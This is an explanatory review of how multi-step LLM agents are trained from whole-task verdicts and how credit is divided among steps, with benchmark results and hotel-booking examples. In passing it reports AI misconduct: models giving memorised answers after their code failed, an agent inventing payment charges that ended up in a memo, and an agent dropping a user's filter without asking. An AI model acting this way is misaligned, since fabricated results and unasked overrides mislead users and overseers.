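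These limits were designed for single replies, and how they are applied matters more in long tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. When the limit applied to the probability of the whole trajectory, a large change in one token's probability could stop the agent from learning from the entire attempt, and the agent completed 53.3% of the test tasks. It completed 64.1% with a limit for each turn and 71.3% with a limit for each token.

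Chen and colleagues also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowered the best version's result from 71.3% to 61.9%. The standard deviation is small for tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, so dividing by it magnifies the signal from those tasks. A single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, but if four of the eight succeed, each success gets only 1. They suspect that an agent learns more from tasks it can sometimes solve.

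The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens in each attempt. It therefore penalizes each token in a failed 4,000-token attempt half as much as each token in a failed 2,000-token attempt, which is odd if the longer attempt failed because the agent kept repeating itself.

### Imitating successful attempts

The simplest method without a reward model is rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which developers collect an agent's attempts, discard the failures and train the agent to reproduce the rest. It needs only pass-or-fail verdicts and an agent that sometimes succeeds. Developers can repeat the process with the improved agent.

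On multi-step tasks, the method copies everything in a successful attempt, including detours and mistakes that happened not to matter. It also copies attempts that passed for the wrong reason. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, when they trained models to solve maths problems using a Python interpreter. Some models had memorised the answer and gave it even though their code had just returned an error. The researchers removed such attempts from the successful set before training.

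The failures that this method discards contain useful information. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO outperformed imitation even when the imitating model kept generating fresh attempts. DeepSeekMath attributes this to GRPO's ability to penalise wrong answers and to vary how strongly it reinforces or penalises each answer. The experiments used maths problems without tools, so they don't show whether the result holds for long tasks. Imitating the current model's successes also worked better than imitating the starting model's, mostly late in training, when the two models had diverged.

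### Direct preference optimization over pairs of attempts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it relies on a known solution to the RLHF problem. For any reward, a formula gives the policy that earns the most while paying a penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO runs this formula backwards and reads a score off the policy. For a trajectory, the score is

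$$S(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(u_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_k \mid x_k)}$$

This measures how much more likely the agent's actions are under the current policy $\pi$ than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry model and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \,[\,S(A) - S(B)\,]\big)$$

for each pair in which an evaluator preferred A to B. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $S(A)$ is 5 and $S(B)$ is −5, the predicted preference for A is $\sigma(1)$, the same 0.73 as before. Training raises the probability of A's actions and lowers that of B's. Actions that both attempts took in the same situation cancel out.

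The method requires two attempts at the same task and a verdict on which is better. The trouble on multi-step tasks comes from the environment. Xiong and colleagues show that, when there are several steps, a trajectory's reward equals

$$\beta S(\tau) + V(x_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \Big( V(x_{k+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1})\big] \Big)$$

where $S$ uses the best policy's probabilities and $V(x)$ is the value of being in situation $x$, meaning the reward that this policy can expect from there after paying the drift penalty. $V(x_1)$ cancels because both attempts begin with the same request. The last sum is luck. It adds up how much better or worse each new situation was than the agent could have expected. A Python interpreter always gives the same output for the same code, so the sum is zero and the DPO formula is exact. A hotel site or a human user may respond differently each time. If attempt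 A found a refundable room only because someone had just cancelled, DPO credits the agent's actions with the whole difference. Xiong and colleagues say that the method is then biased and suggest estimating $V$ with another network, which would give up much of DPO's simplicity.

Text from the environment causes a second problem, which is easy to correct. If DPO is applied carelessly, it treats a tool's output as if the agent had written it. Xiong and colleagues compared DPO with and without this output on four models and two sets of maths problems. Leaving it out raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

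Attempts of unequal length are harder to deal with. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on pairs that each matched an expert's attempt with a worse one by the model. In simulated science experiments, ordinary DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing attempts got longer. Their alternative, DMPO, adjusts for length and gives early steps more weight. With eight steps and a discount factor of 0.9, step 3 would have about two thirds of the weight of step 1, and step 8 would have only 8%. This weighting would suit the hotel task, where the mistake came early, but not a task that fails at the last step.

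DMPO resisted the effect of length, but its overall gains were small. It beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SDPO* (2025) objects that DMPO's derivation counts the discount twice and doesn't justify the length correction. Shi and colleagues themselves call their formula an approximation.

Some versions of DPO make a stronger assumption about the steps. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains robot policies, assumes that each action in the preferred attempt is probably better than the corresponding action in the other. With this assumption, people don't have to label every action, but the assumption is often false when the two attempts took different routes. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) instead takes pairs from the points where two attempts diverge.

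### KTO and single labels

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs neither pairs nor repeated attempts. Each attempt has only a label, "good" or "bad". The multi-step version that Xiong and colleagues derived uses the same score $S(\tau)$ as DPO and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the policy's average drift from the reference model:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_+ \big[1 - \sigma(\beta(S(\tau) - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_- \big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - S(\tau)))\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

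Training pushes the scores of good attempts above the reference point and those of bad attempts below it. Developers can adjust the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ to compensate if one label is much more common. Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, attempts with scores far from the reference point have less influence on the update.

This suits ordinary use, where a person asks an agent to book a hotel once and then says whether they are happy. But the formula doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the task. If no refundable room existed, an agent that honestly reported this might get a "bad" label from a disappointed user, and KTO would treat it like a careless failure, whereas GRPO would compare it with other attempts at the same impossible task. KTO also has DPO's problem with luck, because it uses the same score.

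In the maths experiments, training without pairs lowered accuracy only slightly. KTO's average accuracy was between 0.1 and 1.8 points below DPO's on the four models, and both methods beat imitation on all of them. A program labelled the attempts by checking the final answers, so these labels were far more consistent than users' reactions would be.

### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in several ways on AppWorld. Automatic tests checked whether the agent had made the requested changes and no others. The best method, LOOP, compares each attempt's score with the average score of the other attempts at the same task. Unlike the GRPO runs, it makes several updates from each batch of attempts.

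| Training method | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Imitating successes, one round | 47.9% |
| Imitating successes, repeated rounds | 58.3% |
| GRPO | 58.0% |
| DMPO on pairs of attempts | 59.0% |
| LOOP with GRPO's normalisation | 61.9% |
| LOOP | 71.3% |

Repeated imitation did as well as GRPO here, so a more elaborate update isn't always better. The numbers are averages over five test runs of a single trained model, and repeating the training might change how the methods in the middle of the table rank.

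LOOP shows that one reward per attempt can improve an agent's decisions at individual steps. After training on only 24 scenarios, the agent looked up documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Words such as "assuming" appeared about 30 times less often in its reasoning. For example, the trained agent looked up the user's roommates, whereas before training it had assumed they were the same people as the user's friends on a payment app.

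### Whole conversations against single turns

The tutoring experiment by Lang and colleagues was an early test of whether feedback on the whole interaction works better than feedback on each turn. The teacher agents were small language models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, and another model played the student. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, provided the preferences in place of people.

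The main turn-by-turn agent learned from pairs of replies at the same point in a conversation. For each pair, the judge estimated which reply would be better for the conversation as a whole. Other agents learned from comparisons of complete conversations. One used ordinary RLHF, with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Another used the researchers' method, MTPO, which drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and trains the agent to produce conversations that the judge prefers to the agent's other attempts.

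The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the agents trained on whole conversations to the turn-by-turn agent.

| Method trained on whole conversations | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO, best version | 72% | 95% |

Lang's group also tried a stronger form of turn-by-turn feedback, in which they continued the conversation from each of the two replies and compared the endings. As judged by a smaller model, whole-conversation RLHF still beat this version 59% of the time, and MTPO beat it 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that this version's estimates go out of date as the agent changes, because they are based on how the old agent would have continued.

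Gemini Ultra both provided the training preferences and graded the results in the table, so the agents may partly have learned its particular preferences. Lang and colleagues state that they aimed to match this model's preferences rather than a human rater's.

### Few tests with human labels

Few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 train multi-step agents on human verdicts about whole tasks. Most work on the update methods uses automatic checks, as Chen's group did, or a model judge. *FinTrace* (2026), for example, applies DPO to pairs of attempts at financial research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing the better attempt in each.

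People label whole trajectories mostly to test judges. The phone attempts labelled for Wang and colleagues served this purpose, as do the trajectories in *OSReward* (2026), where three people independently labelled each one. *CueLearner* (2025) instead trains agents on feedback about how to improve their behaviour, and its final experiment uses feedback from real people to train a robot's navigation policy. In its other experiments, programs stood in for people because the number of training runs made human annotators impractical. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used thousands of human comparisons, including 5,500 for each Atari game, but these compared only short clips.

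The number of verdicts needed explains much of this. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains a computer-use agent with GRPO on a pool of 172 tasks, making eight attempts at each. A single pass through the pool would require 1,376 verdicts, and because training changes the agent's behaviour, the next pass would require new ones.

The method rankings above may not carry over to human verdicts, which are wrong more often than those of a well-written automatic check. If an evaluator got one verdict in ten wrong at random, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one error. In a group with only one real success, wrongly passing a failed attempt would give it the same advantage as the successful one.

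## Why one verdict says little about which step mattered

Even a correct verdict on the hotel attempt doesn't show which of the eight steps caused the failure. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described it as "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" involved. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) still uses his wording.

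### Sound steps in failures, bad steps in successes

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so it penalises the hotel agent's seven other steps as heavily as its mistake at step 3.

Conversely, a lucky success can reinforce a bad step. Suppose the agent drops the filter again without asking, and the first hotel it opens happens to offer free cancellation that the booking site failed to list. The user gets the right room, the evaluator passes the attempt, and training makes the agent more likely to drop filters. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) identifies these as the two errors that follow from copying the final reward to every step.

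Over many attempts, the errors tend to cancel. Training makes a sound step more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, as it did with the opening search in the four attempts above. Luck that has nothing to do with the agent's choice helps good and bad options equally often. The average update therefore points the right way, but it can take a great many attempts for the errors to average out.

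Real attempts often mix correct and incorrect steps. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at research, tool-use and customer-service tasks. Depending on the set of tasks, 26% to 64% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 4% to 14% of the steps in successful attempts were incorrect. The first range probably understates how much of the work in failed attempts was competent, because the experts also marked a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. Under that rule, most of the hotel agent's steps after step 3 would count as errors, although it carried them out well.

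Some steps in a successful attempt are neither good nor bad. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that had to put a clean knife on a side table in a simulated house. It first took four steps to visit and open two unrelated drawers. When the researchers removed these steps and replayed the rest, the agent still completed the task. A reward for the outcome would have reinforced all four. They may still have been reasonable, since an agent that doesn't know where the knife is has to look somewhere.

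### Mistakes that surface late

Problems often appear later than the step that caused them. Zhao, Li and colleagues studied 1,794 attempts by coding agents built on 2025 models in *Failure as a Process* (2026). Failed attempts had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In one case, a command to enter the project's folder failed at step 2 without any error message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place and found out only at step 23, when it tried to save the work to version control.

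In 71% of successful attempts, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Giving every step the same reward reinforces the error along with the recovery.

Newer agents on longer tasks show the same delay. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed attempts by six computer-use agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. Mistakes in perception, planning or deciding when to stop remained hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. In a subscription audit, one agent skipped seven real payment profiles at step 14 and made up the charges. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. An evaluator who penalised the step where the problem became visible would have missed the mistake at step 14.

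### How many attempts it takes to compare two options

Suppose the hotel agent succeeds 60% of the time if it asks at step 3 and 40% of the time if it drops the filter. An evaluator judges $n$ attempts with each option. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the measured difference, meaning its typical error due to chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

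A common rule of thumb treats a difference of two standard errors as real. Setting $p_1 - p_2$ equal to two standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For the hotel agent, this is $4 \times 0.48 / 0.04 = 48$ attempts per option. Most steps matter less than the one in this example. The table shows how the number of attempts grows as the effect shrinks, with accurate verdicts and with verdicts that are wrong 10% of the time.

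| Success rates of the two options | Attempts per option, accurate verdicts | Attempts per option, 10% of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 48 | 76 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 198 | about 310 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | about 5,000 | about 7,800 |

The number of attempts needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts, so detecting an effect one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many.

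Even these numbers are too low. With 48 attempts per option, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 94 attempts per option. The calculation also assumes that the agent tries both options equally often. If it asks in only one of every 20 attempts, matching the precision of 48 attempts per option takes about 505 attempts in total, up from 96. Testing many steps also adds false alarms. If no step had any effect, eight independent tests would still have a 31% chance of producing at least one difference larger than two standard errors. With 60 tests, the chance would be 94%.

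Training doesn't have to pass such a test before each update, because it accumulates many small, noisy changes. The AppWorld agent described above improved with one reward per attempt. Still, a single verdict reveals little about a step with a small effect, as these numbers show.

### What mistaken verdicts add

The last column of the table follows from a simple rule. If evaluators wrongly pass a share $f_+$ of failures and wrongly reject a share $f_-$ of successes, and the errors are otherwise random, the measured difference between two options shrinks by the factor

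$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses this factor to explain how random errors weaken the training signal. With 10% errors of each kind, $J$ is 0.8, and a true difference of 0.20 is measured as 0.16. The number of attempts needed depends on the inverse square of the measured difference, so it grows by a factor of roughly $1/J^2$, here 1.56. For the strict model judge in the phone study above, $J$ is about 0.69, which roughly doubles the number of attempts.

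In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a model trained with GRPO improves when $J$ is positive, stalls when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They confirmed this by training a small model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted verdicts. In theory, errors in the verdicts only slow learning as long as $J$ is positive. In practice, training stops at some point, and Gupta and Joshi report that with $J$ at 0.3 their model reached about 15% or 16% accuracy, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8% with accurate verdicts.

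The rule fails when the evaluator's errors depend on what the agent did. An evaluator who sees only the confirmation page would judge dropping the filter to be as good as asking, or better, and more attempts would only make that wrong conclusion more certain.

### Why agents are harder than long answers

Agents' attempts are long, but some single answers are long too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives these typical lengths. A turn is one response by the model, usually followed by a reaction from the environment.

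| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household simulation and online shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

One verdict is less informative when a task has more steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found this pattern throughout a corpus of 1,547 papers on long tasks. Zhang argues that the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the agent's actions vary together, so it doesn't grow by a fixed multiple with each added step. A hard maths answer can contain 20 to 100 reasoning steps, about as many as a software task has turns, but several differences other than length make the problem harder for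 agents.

One reason is hidden state. The agent sees the results of a search but not the hotel's database, and the same search may return different rooms an hour later. This makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad decision or from missing information. If the site wrongly labelled a room "free cancellation", an agent that booked it made a reasonable choice and still failed.

Developers also can't easily go back and see what a different step would have led to. In a maths answer, they can cut the text at some point and let the model continue from there, but the hotel agent has already charged a card and reserved a room. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, avoids simply repeating agents' actions because that may duplicate lasting effects, which here would mean a second booking. Rolling back is also difficult because, as *Planarian* (2026) points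 out, local state, remote state and the agent's own context all have to stay consistent. If developers reset the browser but not the hotel's server, the agent would start again with the room already taken.

The actions in an attempt differ from one another much more than the lines of a proof do. They can include planning, choosing a tool, filling in a form, messaging a user and formatting a report. Zhang argues that a few of these decisions determine most outcomes, and that people can often identify them only afterwards.

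Finally, a step may be impossible to check when the agent takes it. A line of algebra is right or wrong regardless of what follows, but the value of asking the hotel user a question depends on the answer. When several agents work together, each one's action also changes what the others do.

Zhang had two researchers classify 42 methods by which of these difficulties they try to address. They agreed that 32 methods deal with steps that are hard to check, 20 with different kinds of action and 19 with limited replay. Only ten address information that the agent or its log leaves out. These counts reflect the field's priorities rather than how often each difficulty occurs, but missing information can make it impossible to determine how much credit each step deserves.

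### Credit as a difference between outcomes

To say that a step mattered is to make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Zhang defines the credit for action $a$ at step $u$ as

$$\Delta_u(q; \rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \;\big|\; \text{same state } z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho \,\big]$$

Here $R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a})$ is the verdict on an attempt in which the agent takes action $a$ at step $u$, and $a'$ is an alternative action drawn from a chosen distribution $q$. The attempts with $a$ and $a'$ start from the same state $z$, which includes everything that could affect what follows. The symbol $\rho$ covers how the agent continues, when the attempt ends, who judges it and how chance affects the result.

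For step 3 of the hotel task, one would restore the site, the user's situation and the agent's memory to the moment before the choice. One would then run the agent many times from that point, having it ask in some runs and drop the filter in others. If asking led to success at a rate of 0.6 and dropping the filter at a rate of 0.4, asking would receive a credit of +0.2.

That number depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose we compare it with the agent's usual behavior, and the agent asks 25% of the time and drops the filter otherwise. Its average success rate is 0.45, so asking is 0.15 above average and dropping the filter is 0.05 below. This difference from the average is called the action's advantage.

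The credit an action deserves also depends on how the agent behaves later. Li and colleagues give an example where the first action leads to one of two branches. In the "skill" branch, one final action always succeeds and the other always fails. In the "luck" branch, a coin flip decides the outcome, so the final action deserves no credit even when the attempt succeeds. An agent that picks its final action at random succeeds half the time in either branch, so on average its first choice makes no difference. Once the agent has learned the right final action, the skill branch is better.

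The credits for separate steps also needn't add up to the outcome. The hotel agent could have avoided the failure by asking at step 3 or by going back before it paid at step 6. If either change would have worked every time, each step gets full blame for the same failure.

### What restoring the state can settle

Zhang's first proposition is that, in the experiment just described, the average difference between the verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the credit if both actions start from the same restored state and everything in $\rho$ is the same. Chance still causes errors in the estimate, but running more attempts makes them smaller.

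Comparing attempts in an existing log requires two further conditions. The agent must sometimes take each action in the situation being studied, and its choice must not depend on anything else that affects success. If the agent asks a question mainly when suitable rooms are scarce, the attempts where it asks will fail more often, even if asking helps.

Researchers can sometimes restore the state exactly. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that a text record is enough for teams of language models if they read only what the record contains, or if the missing parts are random and the rerun redraws them from the correct distribution. Their guarantee does not hold if anything else affects what follows, as on a live hotel site. Even exact restoration leaves noise. When they ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team using 16 continuations of each, two independent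 rankings correlated at only 0.73.

Feeding the same text back into a language model doesn't exactly restore its internal state. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) estimated the credit of individual tokens in maths answers at points where the model was nearly undecided. Repeating the measurement from saved internal state changed the sign of 9% to 23% of the estimates, counting changes to or from zero. Feeding the text in again instead raised that share by 14 to 28 percentage points. Full reversals from positive to negative were rare, and the extra errors roughly averaged out. These errors came from tiny rounding differences, and software that fixes the order of the calculations removed them.

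### What a text log can hide

The second proposition is that a text log and the outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, no matter how much data there is.

Zhang proves this with a small counterexample, which can be adapted to a booking site. Suppose the site is equally likely to be in red or blue mode. The agent can see the mode in a screenshot, but the log keeps only text, which is the same in both modes. The agent presses button A in red mode and button B in blue mode, and every attempt succeeds.

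Two different sites would produce this log. On the first, A works in both modes and B works only in blue, so always pressing A would succeed every time and always pressing B would succeed half the time. The credit for A over B is therefore +0.5. On the second, B works in both modes and A works only in red, so the credit is −0.5. The agent never presses B in red mode or A in blue mode, so its logs from the two sites are identical, however many more attempts it makes. One restored attempt that presses B in red mode would distinguish the sites, because it would fail on the first and succeed on the second.

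The example is extreme because the agent's choice follows the hidden mode perfectly. It also depends on the log omitting something the agent saw. If the log recorded everything the agent saw, only chance would determine which action it took among attempts with the same history, and comparing the outcomes would be fair. But attempts at long tasks soon diverge, so few would share the same history.

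People who read logs to find the faulty step can also be unsure which one it was. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 failed attempts, each of which earlier annotators had labelled with a single decisive error, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Many of these attempts contained several separate plans, each with its own mistake. The researchers then had a language model propose a faulty step for each plan, corrected that step and reran the task three times from there. Of 99 proposals on one set of tasks, the reruns confirmed 16, partly confirmed 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents failed to carry out the correction.

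## Methods for dividing credit among the steps

Developers can give the steps of an attempt different amounts of credit without having a person label each step, but they need more information than one verdict on one attempt. It can come from a second attempt that starts at the same point, from facts the agent didn't have, from patterns across many attempts, or from a model that reads the record of the attempt.

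### Branching from a shared beginning

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares two agent replies to the same conversation history by the difference between the scores of the two resulting conversations. A reward model scores each conversation once it is over.

To see why this works, let $Q(x, u)$ be the average final score if the agent takes action $u$ in situation $x$ and then carries on with its usual policy. Any one continuation may be lucky or unlucky, but by definition the scores average out at $Q(x, u)$. If $R$ is the final score after action $u$ and $R'$ the final score after action $u'$, then

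$$\mathbb{E}[R - R'] = Q(x, u) - Q(x, u')$$

Zhang's definition of credit uses the same comparison from a shared starting point.

The training method, called REFUEL, has the current agent hold a conversation, returns to one randomly chosen turn and plays out a second continuation. It then fits the new policy so that, as nearly as possible,

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u' \mid x)}\right] = R - R'$$

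where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. If $u$ led to the higher score, its probability has to rise relative to that of $u'$. The fit minimises squared errors, which pulls it towards the average of many noisy differences, and it needs no second network to estimate $Q$.

A single pair of attempts provides little evidence about which action is better. With the success rates assumed earlier, 60% for asking and 40% for dropping the filter, a pair of hotel attempts would favour asking 36% of the time and dropping the filter 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, both attempts would succeed or both would fail.

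In the main test, a large Llama model played the user in conversations of up to five turns, and GPT-4 compared the trained agent's replies with the untrained agent's. By the fifth turn, GPT-4 preferred the agent trained with REFUEL about 59% of the time. The best of the 12 alternative training methods reached 58%, and an untrained model nearly nine times as large reached 55%. Averaged over all five turns, REFUEL led the best alternative by a modest two percentage points or so.

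The branches also have to start from conversations the agent would actually have. In a second test, with the user's questions fixed in advance, REFUEL won 80% of comparisons on one dataset, while a similar method that branched from old recorded conversations won 34%. On another dataset, the gap was much smaller, at 83% to 79%.

REFUEL requires one extra continuation per comparison and a way to return to the branching point. With a simulated user, developers only have to feed the same text to both models again. With the hotel agent, they would need a copy of the booking site that they can reset.

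### A critic that knows the answer

A critic is a model that scores the agent's actions only during training, so it can use information that the agent will never have. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a critic that uses such information and a set of tasks, called ColBench, to test it on.

In ColBench's programming tasks, the agent has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a short description that leaves out important details, such as how to treat unusual inputs. It can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated user, a language model that is given a reference version of the function and answers questions about it in plain language, not code. The agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the agent writes a web page, and the simulated user describes how it differs from a reference page. The final score is the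 similarity between the two pages, computed with an image model.

The critic reads the reference solution along with the conversation. It is itself a language model, and its score for a reply is

$$A(x_k, u_k, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } l \mid x_k, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token } l \mid x_k, c)}$$

where $c$ is the reference solution, $L$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and each probability also depends on the reply's earlier tokens. The score measures how much more likely the reply has become under the critic $\pi_\theta$ than under its untrained copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training uses pairs of attempts at the same task. It adds up the scores in each attempt and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the better attempt gets the higher total.

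Such comparisons constrain only the totals, so the critic has to learn from thousands of attempts what good replies have in common. The reference solution helps because a critic given the code can assess whether a question concerns something the function has to handle.

In the second stage, the agent writes 16 possible replies at each turn and the critic ranks them. DPO then trains the agent to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half. This stage needs no further conversations with the user.

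Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on the programming tasks.

| Training method | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successes | 28.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL beat DPO by 6 percentage points here and by 5.4 on the design tasks, which were scored by how often the agent's page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's. Using a critic without the reference code was worse than using no critic, so the benefit came more from the extra information than from scoring individual turns. An ordinary model judge given the reference code helped only a little in picking good replies, because length and formatting easily skewed its judgments.

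When the researchers left out SWEET-RL's division by $L$, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter and its success rate fell to 3.6%. The method also did worse than DPO when only 3,000 attempts were available for training.

This method mainly requires that somebody has written down the right answer. For the hotel task, developers could include in the critic's input that this user would pay slightly more for a refundable room. The critic could then score a question about price higher than a question about breakfast. For a real user's request, perhaps nobody knows the user's preference until the agent asks.

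### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight methods wait until the outcome is known and then ask which actions were more common in successful attempts than in attempts generally. They use the ratio

$$\rho(x, u) = \frac{P(u \mid x, \text{success})}{P(u \mid x)}$$

Suppose the hotel agent makes 20 attempts. In five of them, it asks the user at step 3, and three of those succeed. In the other 15, it drops the filter, and six succeed because the hotel it picks happens to offer free cancellation. The agent asks in 25% of all attempts but in 33% of the nine successes, so the ratio for asking is 1.33. It drops the filter in 75% of all attempts and 67% of the successes, so that ratio is 0.89.

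Counting is rarely possible, because a language model seldom writes exactly the same thing twice. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate the ratio with the agent's own model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action the agent took. It divides this probability by the average for all steps in the attempt, which stands in for $P(u \mid x)$. It then multiplies the ratio by the attempt's reward, standardises the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

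The substitute for $P(u \mid x)$ is a weak point. A routine action such as clicking "next" is probable with or without knowledge of the outcome, so its true ratio is close to 1, but HCAPO compares it with less predictable steps and may give it extra credit for being predictable. If failures earn a reward of 0, the method also can't find the mistake in a failed attempt, because multiplying by 0 gives every step the same result. Tan and colleagues say that small models may reason too poorly for the estimates to be precise. The extra pass through the model takes about 8% of training time.

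Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid this pass by rewriting the ratio. By Bayes' rule,

$$\rho(x, u) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid x, u)}{P(\text{success} \mid x)} = \frac{\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance of eventual success from situation $x$, and $x'$ is the situation that the action leads to. In the hotel example, the chance of success is 9 in 20, or 0.45, before step 3. It is 0.6 after asking and 0.4 after dropping the filter. The ratios are again 1.33 and 0.89.

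GraphHCA merges identical situations from different attempts into one network, then estimates $\Phi$ by working back from the outcomes, with a small discount for longer routes. A step from situation $x$ to $x'$ receives credit $\log \Phi(x') - \log \Phi(x)$. The method standardises this credit across all actions taken from the same situation and adds it to GRPO's advantage for the attempt.

The table compares the two training signals for step 3 in the 20 hotel attempts. It leaves out the discount and treats the moment just after the question as a single situation.

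| Choice and outcome | Attempts | GRPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, succeeded | 3 | +1.11 | +2.84 |
| Asked, failed | 2 | −0.90 | +0.83 |
| Dropped the filter, succeeded | 6 | +1.11 | +0.53 |
| Dropped the filter, failed | 9 | −0.90 | −1.48 |

GRPO rewards the lucky bookings as much as the questions in successful attempts. GraphHCA rewards those bookings half as strongly, and it encourages asking even in the two attempts that failed. The average signal for asking rises from +0.30 under GRPO to +2.03 under GraphHCA. However, a correct calendar entry in a failed attempt still keeps the −0.90 from the whole attempt, because it doesn't change the chance of success and so its step credit is zero.

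Standardising also removes information about how strong the evidence is. With only two options, one chosen five times and the other 15 times, the step credits are always 1.73 and 0.58 in size, whether the success rates differ by 20 points or by one. If the true success rates are 60% for asking and 40% for dropping the filter, there is still an 18% chance that asking will do worse in a set of 20 attempts. GraphHCA would then push the policy strongly towards dropping the filter. Zhu and colleagues used groups of only eight attempts.

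The derivation assumes that an action always leads to the same next situation, but people can answer the same question differently. If the method treated the user's reply as the next situation, it would credit the agent for asking a generous user and blame it for asking a stingy one. The method also needs attempts that pass through identical situations, which happens often in a simulated house but less often on a website whose prices and listings change.

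Both groups tested their methods on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for the same 7-billion-parameter model. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares the outcomes of attempts that passed through the same situation.

| Method | Reported by | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 66.1% |
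| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 91.4% | 73.8% |
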